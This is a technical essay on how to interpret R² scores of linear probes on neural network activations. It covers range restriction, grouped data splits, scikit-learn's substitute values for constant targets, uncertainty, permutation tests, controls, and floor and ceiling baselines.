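A latitude probe with a root-mean-square error of 10 degrees has an R² of 0.84 on places around the world if their latitudes have a standard deviation of 25 degrees. On places within one region, with a standard deviation of 8 degrees, the same error gives an R² of −0.56. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

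For example, researchers have split the SEED-VIG recordings in different ways. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) traces one difference to the order of file names. The paper that introduced CBraMod describes a split in numerical order, but its released code sorts the names as text, which puts 10 to 19 ahead of 2. The formula above gives σ from any pair of R² and root-mean-square error, so readers can use published scores to infer which order was used. Four published results imply a σ of 0.3175 or 0.3176, which matches the 0.3176 that *NeurDuo-EEG* measured with numerical order. With text order it measured 0.175, and the labels barely vary in three of the four test sessions.

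The split used by Guetschel and colleagues appears to have the same origin. When the subject numbers are sorted as text, the first fifteen are 1, 10 to 19, 2, 20, 21 and 3, which are exactly the training subjects. The next two, 4 and 5, are the validation subjects, and 6 to 9 are the test subjects. The standard deviation of 0.175 and the constant's score of −0.413 also match. If so, nobody chose these four unusual drivers deliberately, and most of the variation in the test targets comes from one driver and the differences between the drivers' averages.

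The table shows what the two orders do to R². The last two rows apply a fixed error to both test sets.

| | Numerical order | Text order |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of test targets | 0.318 | 0.175 |
| R² of the training mean | −0.019 | −0.413 |
| R² for an error of 0.26 | 0.33 | −1.21 |
| R² for an error of 0.204 | 0.59 | −0.355 |

The best published methods have an error of about 0.26 in numerical order. The same error in text order would look like a complete failure. The REVE probe's error of 0.204 would be excellent in numerical order, but this does not make it a better probe, because nearly flat sessions are easier to predict in absolute terms. Even the constant has a smaller error in text order (0.208) than in numerical order (0.321). Neither absolute error nor R² is enough to compare probes across test sets that differ this much.

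A narrow target range lowers the score but cannot make it negative if the only error is noise in the target itself. That noise is part of the target's spread, so σ cannot be smaller than the error the noise causes. A negative score on a large test set requires errors in the predictions themselves, such as an offset or variation unrelated to the target. A narrow range makes those errors larger relative to σ.

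### Random and grouped splits

If SEED-VIG's windows were split at random, the training and test sets would have almost the same mean and spread, and always predicting the training mean would give an R² close to zero. Windows from every driver would also appear in both sets, often only seconds apart, so a probe could do well by recognising features of a particular recording that have nothing to do with drowsiness.

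Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, measured how much this can matter. They used activations from the language model GPT2-XL to predict brain scans of people reading passages of three or four sentences, with one scan per sentence. Earlier studies had split the sentences at random, so sentences from the same passage could be in both the training and the test data. As a control, Feghhi and colleagues built features with no linguistic content, which encoded only which passage a sentence came from and which other sentences in that passage were nearby.

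With random splits, the control predicted the scans better than GPT2-XL did in both of the experiments that Feghhi and colleagues analysed. It accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other. When they instead kept each passage entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers by score nearly reversed. The middle layers went from scoring worst to scoring best, and the correlation between the layers' scores under the two kinds of split was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

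The control cannot succeed when whole passages are held out. The features for a new passage are zero in every training example, so ridge regression gives them zero weight and the probe predicts the training mean. Its R² is exactly 0 with the training-mean baseline, which Feghhi and colleagues use.

Later work on brain scans supports this. In *LITcoder* (2025), which describes a software library for such studies, shuffled folds gave substantially higher scores than continuous blocks of time, and removing the samples at the edges of the blocks lowered the scores further. Researchers now choose the split to suit the dataset. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) groups its folds by passage, story or sentence for three brain datasets and divides the sentences of a fourth at random, which may do no harm if those sentences are unrelated.

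A probe can gain more by identifying groups when the target differs more between them. In the numerically ordered test set of SEED-VIG, 9.8% of the variance lies between sessions, so a probe that identified each session and predicted its average would have an R² of no more than 0.098. For release dates, the share between artists could be far larger, since an artist's songs tend to come from the same few years. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore kept all works by the same creator on the same side of their split, and did the same for buildings in the same complex in New York City.

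A random split tests whether a probe can predict the target for more examples from groups in the training data, while a grouped split tests the harder case of whether the same weights and intercept also work for a new group. Someone building a drowsiness alarm for new drivers needs a grouped split. But if the question is whether a network's activations contain information about drowsiness, a grouped split can be too strict, because the information may be present for every driver even if the probe needs a different intercept for each.

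### Held-out countries and decades

In their 2023 study of places and dates, Gurnee and Tegmark used grouped splits to rule out the possibility that their high scores came only from country membership. Llama-2 might have a separate feature for membership of each country but no representation of where the countries are. A latitude probe could then weight each country's feature by that country's central latitude and predict that latitude for every city in the country. Such a probe would score well on a random split, although it would have learned the countries' latitudes entirely from the training labels.

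They therefore removed one country at a time from the training data and tested the probe on that country's places. For the other datasets they did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. A probe built only on country membership should fail this test, just as the control in the brain study fails on new passages, because the feature for the missing country never appears in training. That feature gets no weight, so the probe should predict locations near the training average for all of the country's places.

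For these tests, Gurnee and Tegmark reported a rank-based measure called proximity error. A city's proximity error is the fraction of places whose predicted locations are closer to the city's true location than the city's own predicted location is. A perfect score is 0, and random predictions give 0.5. They used this measure because an error of 500 km matters far more on the US East Coast than in Siberia.

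On held-out blocks, R² would also have fallen sharply if the probe misplaced a whole country. If the latitudes in a country have a standard deviation of 2 degrees and the probe places the whole country 8 degrees too far north, then b = 4, and the offset alone subtracts b² = 16 from the score. The probe could score about −15 even if it had the right continent and the right order of cities within the country.

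The results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, were as follows.

| Dataset | Block held out | Error with the block in training | Error with the block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
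| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The probes for dates hardly got worse, possibly because most held-out decades lie between two that remain in training, so a linear probe only has to interpolate. The error for countries more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5, while the error for New York boroughs came close to chance.

Plots of the predictions showed that the probes usually placed a missing country in the right direction from the average training location, but not at the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They acknowledged that a hierarchy of membership features could give the same result. A feature for "in South America", for example, would put a held-out Peru roughly in the right place without any finer map. Proximity error can't exclude this,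 because it compares each place with places all over the world and may stay low even if the order within the country is lost. (A 2026 reassessment of these probes comes up in the later section on what negative scores say about a representation.)

### Separating an offset from a lost relation

Researchers can test directly whether a probe fails on a new group because of its intercept and scale or because of its weights. They keep the weights fixed, set aside some labelled examples from the new group as calibration data, and regress the true targets on the probe's predictions:

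corrected prediction = α + β × original prediction

This correction estimates only two numbers, the intercept and the slope β, instead of thousands. Researchers then apply it to the group's remaining examples and compute R² there. It helps to fit the intercept first, with β fixed at 1, and then fit both. With enough calibration data, the first step removes the b² term and gives an R² of k(2r − k), and the second gives an R² of r².

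The table applies this to four imaginary probes that all start at −0.35.

| Fault | r | k | b | Original R² | New intercept | New intercept and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Too much spread | 0.6 | 1.44 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.36 |
| Relation lost | 0 | 0.59 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Constant prediction | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | −0.35 | 0 | 0 |

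A useful relation carried over to the new group for the first two probes but not for the last two. A negative β means that predictions and targets move in opposite directions in the new group, so even a good corrected score doesn't show that the original relation held.

Once the probe has used labels from the new group, the constant baseline has to use them too, by predicting the mean of the calibration targets. On SEED-VIG, this constant would score close to 0 instead of −0.413. A recalibrated probe that scored 0.05 would therefore beat it by about 0.05, but comparing the probe with the old constant would exaggerate the gap to about 0.46.

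If the offset differs between drivers, calibrating on two drivers will not remove it from two others. Each driver then needs a separate intercept, and the corrected score describes only how well the probe follows changes within a driver. The calibration windows should come from several parts of the session, with gaps between them and the test windows. Using only the first ten minutes would calibrate the probe on the driver's most alert period and introduce a new offset for the rest of the drive.

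Estimating an intercept and a scale from c independent calibration examples raises the expected squared error by a fraction of about 2/c, or 10% with 20 examples. Neighbouring windows are so similar that a whole driving session may contain fewer than 20 independent examples.

If recalibration does not help, researchers can train a new probe on part of the new group's data and test it on the rest, again keeping related examples together. A good score would mean that the activations contain the target in this group but the weights from the training groups do not fit it. If the new probe also fails, the target may be missing from the activations, or there may be too few examples to fit so many weights. A single driver's 885 windows would be far too few for an unpenalised probe with 5,000 features.

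## When R² is undefined and what software returns instead

In three of the four SEED-VIG test sessions selected by text order, the drowsiness labels barely vary, so even a small error gives a very low R². If the test targets do not vary at all, their mean predicts them exactly, and the baseline's squared error is zero. R² then has no finite value because its formula divides by that error. Several common libraries still return 0 or 1, which looks just like a real score.

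### How a probe ends up without a score

When the test target is constant and the probe makes any error, the formula divides a positive number by zero and R² is minus infinity. This usually happens when the target varies in the training data but not in the test fold. Suppose a probe predicts the number of equations in a text, and only two of 200 texts contain any. With five folds, the target is zero for every text in at least three of them. Grouped splits can also make the test target constant by design, as when a probe predicts the year of publication and each fold holds out a single year.

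If the probe predicts a constant target perfectly, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which computers record as NaN ("not a number"). For example, a robot simulator might save the height of a table that never moves in every scene. Least squares with an intercept then sets every weight to zero and the intercept to that height, so the probe also predicts the test data perfectly without using the activations.

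When a test set has only one example, that example's target value is also the test-set mean, so the baseline's error is always zero. This happens in every fold of leave-one-out cross-validation and in any held-out group with one member.

A score can also be missing because of an error before scoring. The largest number in the standard 16-bit format is 65,504, so a larger activation becomes infinite when a researcher saves it in that format. Standardising it then gives NaN, and the regression may stop with an error or produce a NaN score. Researchers can fix this by repairing the activations, whereas a constant target requires different test data.

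These definitions assume the test-mean baseline. With the training-mean baseline, R² is usually defined even when the test target is constant. If the training mean is 0.5, every test target is 0.2 and the probe always predicts 0.3, R² is 1 − 0.01/0.09 ≈ 0.89. This score shows only that the probe's predictions are closer to the target than the training mean is, since the test targets have no variation to predict.

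A constant training target is harder to notice because R² can still be finite and look ordinary. If the only two texts with equations, one each, land in the same test fold of 40 texts, the probe trains only on zeros and predicts zero for every text. Its R² on that fold is −0.05, even though it had no chance to learn anything.

### scikit-learn's substitutes

The *r2_score* function in scikit-learn returns NaN for fewer than two examples. For a constant target, it replaces NaN with 1.0 and minus infinity with 0.0, unless the user sets *force_finite* to False.

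The documentation illustrates this with three targets of −2. If all three predictions are −2, the score is 1.0. Adding 0.00000001 to the last prediction lowers the score to 0.0, although the squared error is only 10⁻¹⁶. With *force_finite* off, the two scores are NaN and minus infinity. An error of 1,000 would also score 0.0 by default, so the substituted score doesn't reflect how large the error is.

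Here is what this could do to a layer-by-layer table for an imaginary robot simulator.

| Target | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Variation in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.66 | Varies in training and test |
| Table height | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Same value in every scene |
| Drawer opening | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Varies in training, closed in every test scene |

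Neither target can show what the layers represent, but without the last column, a reader would conclude that every layer represents the table height perfectly and that none represents the drawer. The height scores 1.00 only because an exact least-squares solution reproduces it to the last digit. A probe trained by gradient descent would probably be off by a tiny amount and score 0.00 at every layer. Real held-out scores are almost never exactly 0 or 1, so the unrounded numbers would look suspicious, but rounding to two decimals makes them look normal.

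Explained variance gets the same substitutes, but scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._regression* subtracts the average error before checking whether the predictions are perfect. If the drawer is at 0 in every test scene and a probe always predicts 0.25, the explained variance is therefore 1.0, while R² is 0.0.

The code makes these substitutions only if the computed denominator is exactly zero, and rounding can make it nonzero even when all the targets are equal. In 64-bit arithmetic, the mean of three targets of 0.1 is computed as 0.10000000000000002, which gives a denominator of about 6 × 10⁻³⁴. If the probe predicts 0.2 each time, R² is about −5 × 10³¹ instead of 0.0. Whether the code substitutes a score for a constant target can therefore depend on the target's value and the number of test examples.

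#### Why the default is finite

According to the documentation, this is the default because non-finite scores would "pollute" larger experiments such as a grid search with cross-validation. If one fold has a constant target, every ridge penalty can have an average score of minus infinity, so the search cannot rank them.

Suppose a probe scores 0.4 and 0.5 on two ordinary folds with one penalty, and 0.3 and 0.4 with another, while the targets in a third fold are constant. If the software substitutes 0.0 for the undefined score, the averages are 0.30 and 0.23, so the search still picks the better penalty. The ranking doesn't change as long as every penalty gets the same substitute. This is a good reason to use the default for choosing a penalty, but not for reporting the result, because 0.30 is a third lower than the average of 0.45 over the two folds where R² is defined.

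The option has no effect when R² is computed on a single example, where the result is NaN either way. A leave-one-out search scores one example at a time, so it should use squared error, which is defined for a single example.

When a fit fails during cross-validation, current versions of scikit-learn record NaN for that fold by default and issue a warning. According to its changelog, scikit-learn began raising an error in version 1.1 if every fit fails. Partial failures can still go unnoticed because some averaging functions, including the default in pandas, skip NaN, so an average over ten folds may include only seven.

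### Older versions and other libraries

Scikit-learn made this substitution before its documentation mentioned it. A copy of *Source code for sklearn.metrics.regression* from around version 0.19 or 0.20 already contains the substitution, with a comment that a constant target "is not interesting for scoring a regression anyway". The version 1.0 page for *sklearn.metrics.r2_score* still did not mention constant targets. Version 1.1 added the *force_finite* parameter, and its documentation described the two substitutes as existing behaviour.

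The old code also had no check for single examples. It scored a leave-one-out fold 1.0 if the prediction was exact and 0.0 otherwise, so the average over folds would have been 0.0 for nearly every probe, however accurate. The documentation for scikit-learn 0.20 gives no rule for single examples, while the documentation for 0.22 lists NaN as the result, so the same analysis could give 0.0 in an older version and NaN in a newer one.

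cuML, which runs machine-learning methods on graphics processors, has the same option and default as scikit-learn, but TorchMetrics, a collection of scores for the PyTorch framework, differs. Its documentation gives a score of 0 for "near constant targets", without defining "near" or making an exception for perfect predictions. TorchMetrics raises an error if there are fewer than two examples.

A third library, PyTorch's torcheval, can return minus infinity. In *R2 score return -inf*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user with 236 targets got minus infinity from torcheval but had no problem with scikit-learn on the same data. Someone replied that a target might be constant and that they had found no equivalent of *force_finite* in torcheval. A single constant target with a score of minus infinity would make the average across all 236 minus infinity. If that was the cause, the problem was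 visible in torcheval's score but not in scikit-learn's.

### Targets that barely vary

A simulator variable that should be constant may change slightly because of numerical noise. Its R² is then finite but can be extremely negative, which is an extreme case of range restriction. In the table, the probe's root-mean-square error stays at 0.1 while the spread of the targets shrinks.

| Standard deviation of test targets | R² |
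|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −99 |
| 0.001 | −9,999 |
| 0 | Minus infinity, or 0.0 by default in scikit-learn |

As the target's spread shrinks, the score falls without limit, then jumps to 0.0 when the target becomes exactly constant. Slight noise in a simulator can turn an apparent null result into the worst score in a table, even though the network is the same and the predictions have barely changed.

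#### Averaging over several targets

One nearly constant target can dominate the equal-weight average that scikit-learn returns by default. The variance-weighted option gives each target a weight equal to its baseline error. If target j has probe error Eⱼ and baseline error Vⱼ, the average is

Σ Vⱼ(1 − Eⱼ/Vⱼ) / Σ Vⱼ = 1 − Σ Eⱼ / Σ Vⱼ

This adds up the errors of all targets before dividing, as pooled R² adds up the errors of all folds. The next table applies both averages to an object's two horizontal coordinates and its height. The horizontal coordinates each have a variance of 1, and their R² scores are 0.8 and 0.6.

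| Height in the test data | R² for height | Equal weights | Variance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.01, error 0.1 | −99 | −32.5 | 0.695 |
| Constant, error 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.467 | 0.700 |
| Constant, perfect predictions | 1.0 | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| Constant, error 0.1, *force_finite* off | Minus infinity | Minus infinity | NaN |

With equal weights, the average ranges from −32.5 to 0.8, although the probe predicts the horizontal coordinates equally well in every row. With variance weights, the finite averages are nearly the same. The NaN in the last row comes from multiplying minus infinity by a weight of zero.

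Variance weighting also has faults. It gives a constant target zero weight and so ignores its error, but it counts the error on a nearly constant target in full. If the height error were 1 instead of 0.1, the variance-weighted average would be 0.20 for the nearly constant height but still 0.70 for the constant one. The weights depend on units too, so recording one coordinate in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its weight by 10,000 and makes the average depend almost entirely on that coordinate. The method therefore suits targets with the same unit, such as coordinates in metres, better than a mixture of distances and angles.

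If every target is constant, the current code weights them equally. If one of two such targets is predicted perfectly and the other is not, it returns 0.5, where the older code returned 0.0.

### A rule without substitutes

Khodagholi and Yousefi (2026), in *Representable but Unlearned*, study networks that predict how strongly short RNA molecules silence a gene. They report pooled R², never average it over folds or groups, and treat it as undefined when the targets have zero variance. Similarly, they omit the correlation instead of recording it as zero when either the predictions or the targets are constant or nearly so.

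One of their data sources shows why they avoid averaging R² over sources. Its 20 measurements have a variance of only 0.000711, and one network has an R² of about −93.78 on them. This corresponds to a mean squared error of 0.067, slightly lower than the network's error of 0.071 on the whole benchmark, where its pooled R² is 0.011. Even if the network had scored 0.5 on each of the other sixteen sources, its average R² would be about −5.

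The rule makes R² undefined only when the variance is exactly zero, so this source still has a score of −93.78. Khodagholi and Yousefi store the target variance and the number of measurements with each source's score to make such scores interpretable. Pooling the sources here would do little to raise the R² of a model that predicted only each source's average, since differences between sources account for just 4% of the variance.

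Their protocol also covers failed fits. If a fit produces a non-finite loss, gradient or validation score, they use the training mean as its prediction, flag the fit and report the failure rate separately. Without the flag, a failed fit would look like a probe that found no signal, because predicting the training mean typically gives an R² near zero.

### Checks before scoring

A researcher can separate all of these cases before computing any R², using only the targets, the activations and the predictions.

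1. Check the activations, targets and predictions for NaN and infinite values, and compare the number of completed fits with the number planned. Label any problem "invalid input" or "failed fit" and record the error message.
2. Count the test examples in each fold or group. Label a fold with one example "too few examples", and pool its squared error with the errors of the other folds if the design allows.
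3. Subtract the smallest test target from the largest, separately for each target and fold. If the difference is zero, label the case "constant test target" and record the probe's error in the target's own units. The range is safer than the variance here, because equal numbers always have a range of exactly zero, whatever the rounding in their mean.
4. Do the same for the training targets. If they are constant, label the case "constant training target", even if R² is finite.
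5. Compare the standard deviation of the remaining test targets with a minimum chosen before seeing any scores. The resolution of the measurement is a sensible minimum, for example 1 millimetre for a position. Label anything below it "nearly constant" and keep the error, the standard deviation and the R² together.
6. Score the other cases with *force_finite* set to False and *multioutput* set to "raw_values", which returns a separate score for each target. Any constant target that the earlier checks missed will then usually appear as NaN, minus infinity or an absurdly large negative number instead of a plausible 0.0 or 1.0.

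## What a negative score says about the representation

Some probes still have an R² below zero after substitute values and failed fits are excluded. One can interpret such a score as a failed regression, a fact about the activations or a fact about the network's behaviour, and each interpretation needs different evidence.

### Four claims

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This fitted probe predicts badly | These weights do worse than a constant on this kind of test data | A held-out score and its uncertainty |
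| No linear probe could do well | Even the best weights would explain almost none of the target's variance | Enough training data, a suitable penalty and a control of known strength |
| The activations lack the information | No function of the activations, linear or not, predicts the target | Inputs with different targets but identical activations, or an input that does not reveal the target |
| The network does not use it | The output would be the same without this information | Changes to the input or the activations, and their effect on the output |

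If the activations lack the information, no linear probe can predict it well, so any fitted probe will do badly. But a fitted probe can do badly even when another linear probe would do well, and all linear probes can do badly even when the activations contain the information. If the information is absent, the model can't use it in computations that depend on those activations alone. A probe usually reads one token at one layer, though, and the information may reach the output through another token.

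A probe's R² can fall far below zero even when the activations encode the target well. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) probed DINOv3, a pretrained image network, on computer-drawn scenes with the same layout of people and animals in two styles, aquatic and western. Ridge probes trained and tested within one style predicted the positions with an average R² of 0.82. When the probes were tested on the other style, R² fell as low as −58.8. After the researchers rescaled the predictions using half of the new scenes, the scores rose to 0.16 for one direction of transfer and 0.31 for the other. The −58.8 shows that the probe's scale did not carry over, but it is not evidence that the activations lack the positions, which a new probe could read well.

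### The uncertainty of a score

Any estimate of R² from a finite sample is uncertain, but most studies report only the estimate. Hawinkel and colleagues derived a standard error for their pooled R². Their method, the delta method, treats the ratio of the probe's mean squared error to the constant's as approximately linear for small errors in either one. One can write the result as

SE(R²) ≈ (1 − R²) √(u² + v² − 2ρuv)

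where u is the relative standard error of the probe's mean squared error, v is the same for the constant, and ρ is the correlation between the two estimates.

For roughly normal targets, v is √(2/(N − 1)), where N is the total number of examples. It is harder to estimate u, because cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing, so the errors are not independent. Hawinkel and colleagues estimate u with a second round of cross-validation inside the training folds. To estimate ρ, they leave out examples one at a time, or resample the data, and measure how the two errors vary together.

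The standard error of R² depends heavily on the correlation ρ between the two errors. A sample with unusually spread-out targets raises both errors, so their ratio changes less than either one. With 62 examples, v is 0.18. If u is also 0.18 and R² is near zero, the standard error is 0.26 when ρ is zero but only 0.06 when ρ is 0.95.

Hawinkel and colleagues applied this to 62 rapeseed plants, predicting five traits from the activity of 5,000 genes. For the width of the root system, R² was −0.02 with a standard error of 0.17 (95% interval −0.35 to 0.31). To test whether R² is zero or less, they divide the estimate by its standard error and compare the result with a normal distribution. The ratio is −0.12 and the one-sided p-value is 0.55. The data are no evidence that the genes help to predict root width, but they aren't good evidence that the genes don't help either, since an R² of 0.3 would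 also be compatible with them.

The genes predicted other traits of the same plants better. The width of one leaf scored 0.72, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.86, and the number of seeds scored 0.42, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.82. But a significant score for one target and a negative score for another do not establish that the two targets differ. When Hawinkel and colleagues tested the difference between the seed and root scores, the p-value was 0.16.

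The interval also describes only the R² of this procedure when trained on 62 plants, and the score might be higher with 600. Hawinkel and colleagues list three possible reasons for an R² below zero: the predictors contain too little information, the sample is too small to fit the model, or the model does not suit the task. The interval does not show which reasons apply. In their simulations, the interval was also usually too wide when the features carried no signal, which is the case of most interest here.

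For an unpenalised probe, one can also put limits on q, the share of variance that the best linear probe would explain. With 1,000 training examples and 768 independent dimensions, a target with no signal has an expected R² of −3.32. Even on a very large test set, the score would vary between training samples with a standard deviation of about 0.35, so a researcher might report −3.3 with an interval from −4.0 to −2.6. The earlier formula for q converts this into a range from −0.16 to 0.17. A score of −3.3 therefore makes it unlikely that any linear probe could explain more than 17% of the variance, whereas the much higher score of −0.02 for root width supports no such limit.

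### Scores from shuffled targets

Many researchers judge a score by comparing it with scores from shuffled targets. They reassign the targets to the examples at random, refit the probe, choose its penalty again and score it. After 999 shuffles, they count the shuffled scores at least as high as the real one, add one and divide by 1,000 to get the p-value.

The shuffled scores centre below zero because a probe fitted to shuffled targets still learns weights from noise, so its predictions vary without any relation to the test targets. Hawinkel and colleagues object to permutation tests partly because the score expected by chance is an unknown value below zero. In the unpenalised example, the expected score is −3.32, and about 95% of shuffled scores would fall between −4.0 and −2.6. For a well-tuned ridge probe, it is just below zero.

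So a negative score can be better than chance. If the real score in that example is −2.0, hardly any shuffle will score that high, and the formula gives q = 0.31. The mean still predicts better than this probe, but the activations contain a fairly strong linear signal. A probe can therefore have R² ≤ 0, which means its predictions are no more useful than the mean, and still pass a permutation test, which checks whether the activations and the target are related at all.

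The shuffle has to preserve any grouping in the data. In the earlier example of 50 dated documents with 200 tokens each, researchers should shuffle the dates among the documents. Shuffling them among individual tokens creates 10,000 nearly independent targets, so the shuffled scores vary too little and the real score looks more unusual than it is.

### Positive controls

A high p-value on a permutation test may mean there is no linear signal or that the study could not have detected one. A positive control helps distinguish the two. The simplest is a variable that earlier work has decoded from the same kind of activations, such as text length for a language model. Researchers run it through the same files, folds and penalty grid as the real target. If the control also fails, they should look for a fault such as activations paired with the wrong examples.

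If a positive control is easier to probe than the networks being tested, its success is weak evidence that the probe would have found the same information in them. Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, probed ten networks that predict the properties of molecules from their atoms. One target was an energy gap between two electron orbitals. Steier first removed from the activations everything that a linear regression on the molecule's chemical composition could explain. With only 50 molecules, a probe of one network, PaiNN, scored 0.296, while all the networks trained to predict total energy had negative scores. With 2,000 molecules, those networks scored between 0.08 and 0.36. A researcher who relied on PaiNN as a positive control at 50 molecules would have wrongly concluded that the networks trained on total energy had lost the information.

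A synthetic target avoids this problem because the researcher chooses its strength:

y = √q · s + √(1 − q) · e

Here s is a weighted sum of the study's activations, scaled to variance 1, and e is random noise with variance 1. The best linear probe of this target has an R² of q. The researcher draws new weights and noise many times and runs the complete procedure each time. The proportion of runs that pass the study's test is the detection rate for a signal of strength q at the study's n and d.

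The table gives approximate detection rates for 768 independent dimensions of equal variance, with 1,000 training and 1,000 test examples. A signal counts as detected if the result is higher than 95% of results for targets with no signal.

| Strength (q) | Expected R², no penalty | Detected by R², no penalty | Detected by correlation, no penalty | Detected by correlation, very strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
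| 0.05 | −3.11 | 13% | 23% | 54% |
| 0.10 | −2.89 | 27% | 56% | 95% |
| 0.20 | −2.46 | 72% | 97% | over 99% |
| 0.30 | −2.03 | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |

An unpenalised probe judged by R² would miss a signal of 0.10 about three times in four. If it found no signal, we could conclude that a linear probe is unlikely to explain 30% of the variance, but not that there is no linear signal. Correlation does better on the same predictions because the overall size of the fitted weights varies a lot between training samples, which changes R² but does not affect the correlation. The very strong penalty helps further, although the probe's R² would then be so close to zero that it would be easy to dismiss.

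These rates depend on the dimensions being independent and having equal variance. In real activations, a ridge probe detects signals in high-variance directions far more easily than in low-variance ones, so the researcher should plant targets in both. The synthetic target is exactly linear, and the researcher computes it from the stored activations, so this control will pass even if the real labels are matched to the wrong examples. The control with the known variable will fail in that case, so the researcher should run both.

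### Floors and ceilings

The controls concern what a procedure can find. It is also worth asking how much there was to find. Garg compares each probe with two reference points. The floor is the best score from a simple part of the input, which the researcher names in advance, and the ceiling is the best score from the whole input. The share of the available range that the probe recovers is

recovered share = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

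In Garg's networks for combining the results of several studies, this share held steady while raw R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The simple input was each study's reported sampling error, which became dominant when the data changed. The twelvefold rise in the largest network's own prediction error also suggests a damaged representation, but most of the drop in R² came from the data, because the ceiling fell by over 40% while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09.

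The network computes its activations from the input, so no probe can, on average, predict the target better than the best possible prediction from the input itself. If this ceiling on R² is near zero, a failed probe is not evidence about the quality of the network. For example, no probe could predict the birth years of people with invented names, and estimation error would push many of the scores below zero.

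Researchers have to estimate the ceiling by fitting regressions to the full input. The estimate tends to be too low, which makes the recovered share too high. For language models, they can't make even this estimate, because predicting a town's latitude from its name requires knowledge that the probe's training data do not contain. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 in those cases.

#### When the floor is below zero

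The recovered share stops making sense when the estimated floor is well below zero. If the estimated floor is −0.5, the ceiling is 0.5 and the probe scores 0, the formula gives a recovered share of one half, even though the probe predicts no better than a constant. The true floor can't be negative, since a predictor can always ignore its inputs and output the mean. A strongly negative estimate means the simple regression did not generalize to the test data. Garg therefore reports raw scores in such cases but keeps slightly negative floors, which estimation noise produces when the true floor is about zero.

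A floor can fail this way in classification. Garg trained a classifier on the wording of true and false statements that one number is larger than another, then tested it on statements that one number is smaller than another. Its accuracy was 0%, compared with 50% for guessing, because every cue had reversed. In regression, the same reversal would give a negative correlation and a strongly negative R². Benchmarks with an unusual test set can have the same problem. On SEED-VIG, even predicting the training mean gives an R² of −0.413.

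#### The probes for places and dates

Garg also reassessed the probes that Gurnee and Tegmark used to predict places and dates from Llama-2's activations. The floor in this case is the best held-out score among several regressions, some of them nonlinear, that use only the spelling of each name, in the form of counts of its two- to four-character sequences.

| Dataset | Spelling floor | Probe R², 7B model | Probe R², 70B model | Recovered share, 7B | Recovered share, 70B |
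|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Spelling explains a surprising amount about places around the world, and the probes explain much more, except in New York City. There, the floor's 95% interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37, and the larger model's score lies inside it while the smaller model's lies below it. Many of the names contain a borough or a number that reveals the location, and Garg concludes that these scores can't be used to distinguish a map of the city from such cues. This is consistent with the earlier test with held-out boroughs, where the error was close to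 chance.

The smaller model's recovered share is negative even though its R² is 0.22, so a negative recovered share does not imply a negative R². The model's probe recovered less than a regression on the letters of the same names did, perhaps because the activations at the last token contain little linearly decodable information about the earlier spelling.

A good baseline also makes a failed probe easier to interpret. For New York locations, a baseline that uses the spelling of place names reaches an R² of 0.33 with the same training places and split as the activation probe. If the activation probe had scored below zero, neither the targets nor the test set could have explained the failure.

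### Does a failure tell more than a success?

A successful probe may be weaker evidence about a network than it appears, because untrained activations can also give high scores. Kutluozen and colleagues prove a version of this for wide layers of random features, which are fixed random functions of the input. Suppose that the target equals a weighted average over infinitely many such functions, with weights that are not too large. The d functions in a layer are then a random sample of the functions in that average, and the squared error of the sample average shrinks in proportion to 1/d. A linear probe on a wide enough layer can therefore predict the target to any desired accuracy.

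In a simulation with two hidden coordinates, a fixed set of 256 random cosine functions turned each pair of coordinates into an input for an untrained two-layer network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could read the coordinates from it almost perfectly, just as it could from a trained network.

Kutluozen and colleagues reversed the regression, predicting the activations from the coordinates, to measure how much of the variance in each network's activations the coordinates explained. At a width of 1,024, they explained about 20% in the untrained network and 99% in a network trained with a strong penalty on its weights. A probe's R² does not show whether a variable explains most of the variance in the activations or only a tiny part of it.

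Some real networks are too narrow for the theorem to matter much. On the drawn scenes, a probe of the pretrained DINOv3 network, with 768 activations, predicted positions with an average R² of 0.88. An untrained copy scored 0.33 with the same ridge penalty and 0.66 when the researchers chose its penalty by cross-validation. The fixed penalty was too strong for the untrained copy because its activations vary less than the pretrained network's. Under that penalty, the untrained copy scored 0.17 for the small animals and 0.41 for the people.

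Fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of the network helps explain why a probe failed on the trained one. If R² is 0.66 for the untrained copy and 0 for the trained network, with the same data and a well-chosen penalty, training has changed the representation so that a linear probe can no longer recover the variable. If R² is 0 for both, the variable may be hard to compute from the input.

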